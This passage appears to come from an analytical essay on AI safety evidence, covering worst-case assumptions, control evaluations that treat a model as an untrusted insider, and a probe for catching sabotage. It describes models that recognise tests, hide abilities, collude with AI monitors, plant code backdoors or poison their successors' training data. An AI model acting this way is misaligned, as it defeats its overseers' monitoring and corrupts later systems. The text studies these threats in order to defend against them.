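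The 40% reflects the choice of papers more than the state of the field. All four papers on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and robustness reported such results, and none of the six on human feedback or interpretability did. A sample with more papers on red-teaming would have scored higher. The zero also needs careful interpretation, because a paper can't cite a check made after it was published. For example, Cooney and colleagues did the kind of checking that Navaie wants when they found the error in the threshold of Apollo's probe, but Apollo's original paper couldn't have mentioned it.

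Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of his principles. None of them had a structured record of uncertainties. In his figures, independent verification averaged between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four areas of research, although he writes that it too scored near zero. The finding about uncertainties is therefore firmer, and a table like the one for the sabotage example would be an easy way to record them.

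### Assuming the worst only of an adversary

An appealing way to combine the two kinds of assumption is to assume the worst about whatever may be optimising against us and measure the rest. The Alignment Research Center plans to divide its work roughly this way, analysing the model and sampling the data it will meet. Winer extends the caution to the model's parts. No single neuron can be deceptive, but neurons can work together, so inspecting them one at a time could miss a deception that depends on all of them. He wants to break the model into simple pieces that can't combine to deceive. This requires the pieces to be independent, and independence also determined how much a second method was worth.

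Developers can't follow the rule literally where it calls for worst-case assumptions, because no safeguard withstands an opponent with unlimited abilities. They have to measure what the model can do, even if they assume the worst about its goals. Google DeepMind proposes a similar approach, treating a model as an untrusted insider. In its control evaluations, a team prompts or retrains the model to try to cause harm, and the developer checks whether the safeguards hold. A model could still hide some of its abilities, but retraining it to attack makes that harder.

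The part of the rule about measurement is also difficult to apply, because many measurements depend on the model itself. A model that recognises a test can change the result. If other AI systems do the monitoring, they may be misaligned themselves and fail to report what they see, which is why Google DeepMind wants arguments from supervision to withstand collusion. Training can also make an instrument less reliable. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among the August disclosures that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Reasoning that training has rewarded for looking good is weaker evidence of what a model is doing, so a developer needs to know each instrument's history as well as its accuracy.

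A model can also affect its surroundings. Two of the eight routes in Anthropic's August report involve a model that plants backdoors in code or poisons the training data of its successors. Once a suspect model has been able to alter a dataset, measurements of that dataset can no longer be grouped with the other measurements.

Some of the worst dangers involve no adversary. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this, so they ruled it out by theoretical analysis. Similarly, in the hacking exercise where Mythos 5 attacked real organisations, it would have been sensible to assume the network might be open, whatever the model's aims were. The rule works better if developers also assume the worst wherever a mistake would be irreversible and they can't safely test for it first.

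If the company in the sabotage example assumes the worst about the model's aims, it has to replace the 2% chance of an attempt with 100%. The probe would then have to catch 99.5% of attempts instead of 75% to keep the overall risk at 0.5%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600 staged attempts without a miss, and the probe missed 30 out of 200. The company would have to find a much better detector, add safeguards that fail for different reasons, or keep the model away from work where sabotage could do serious harm.
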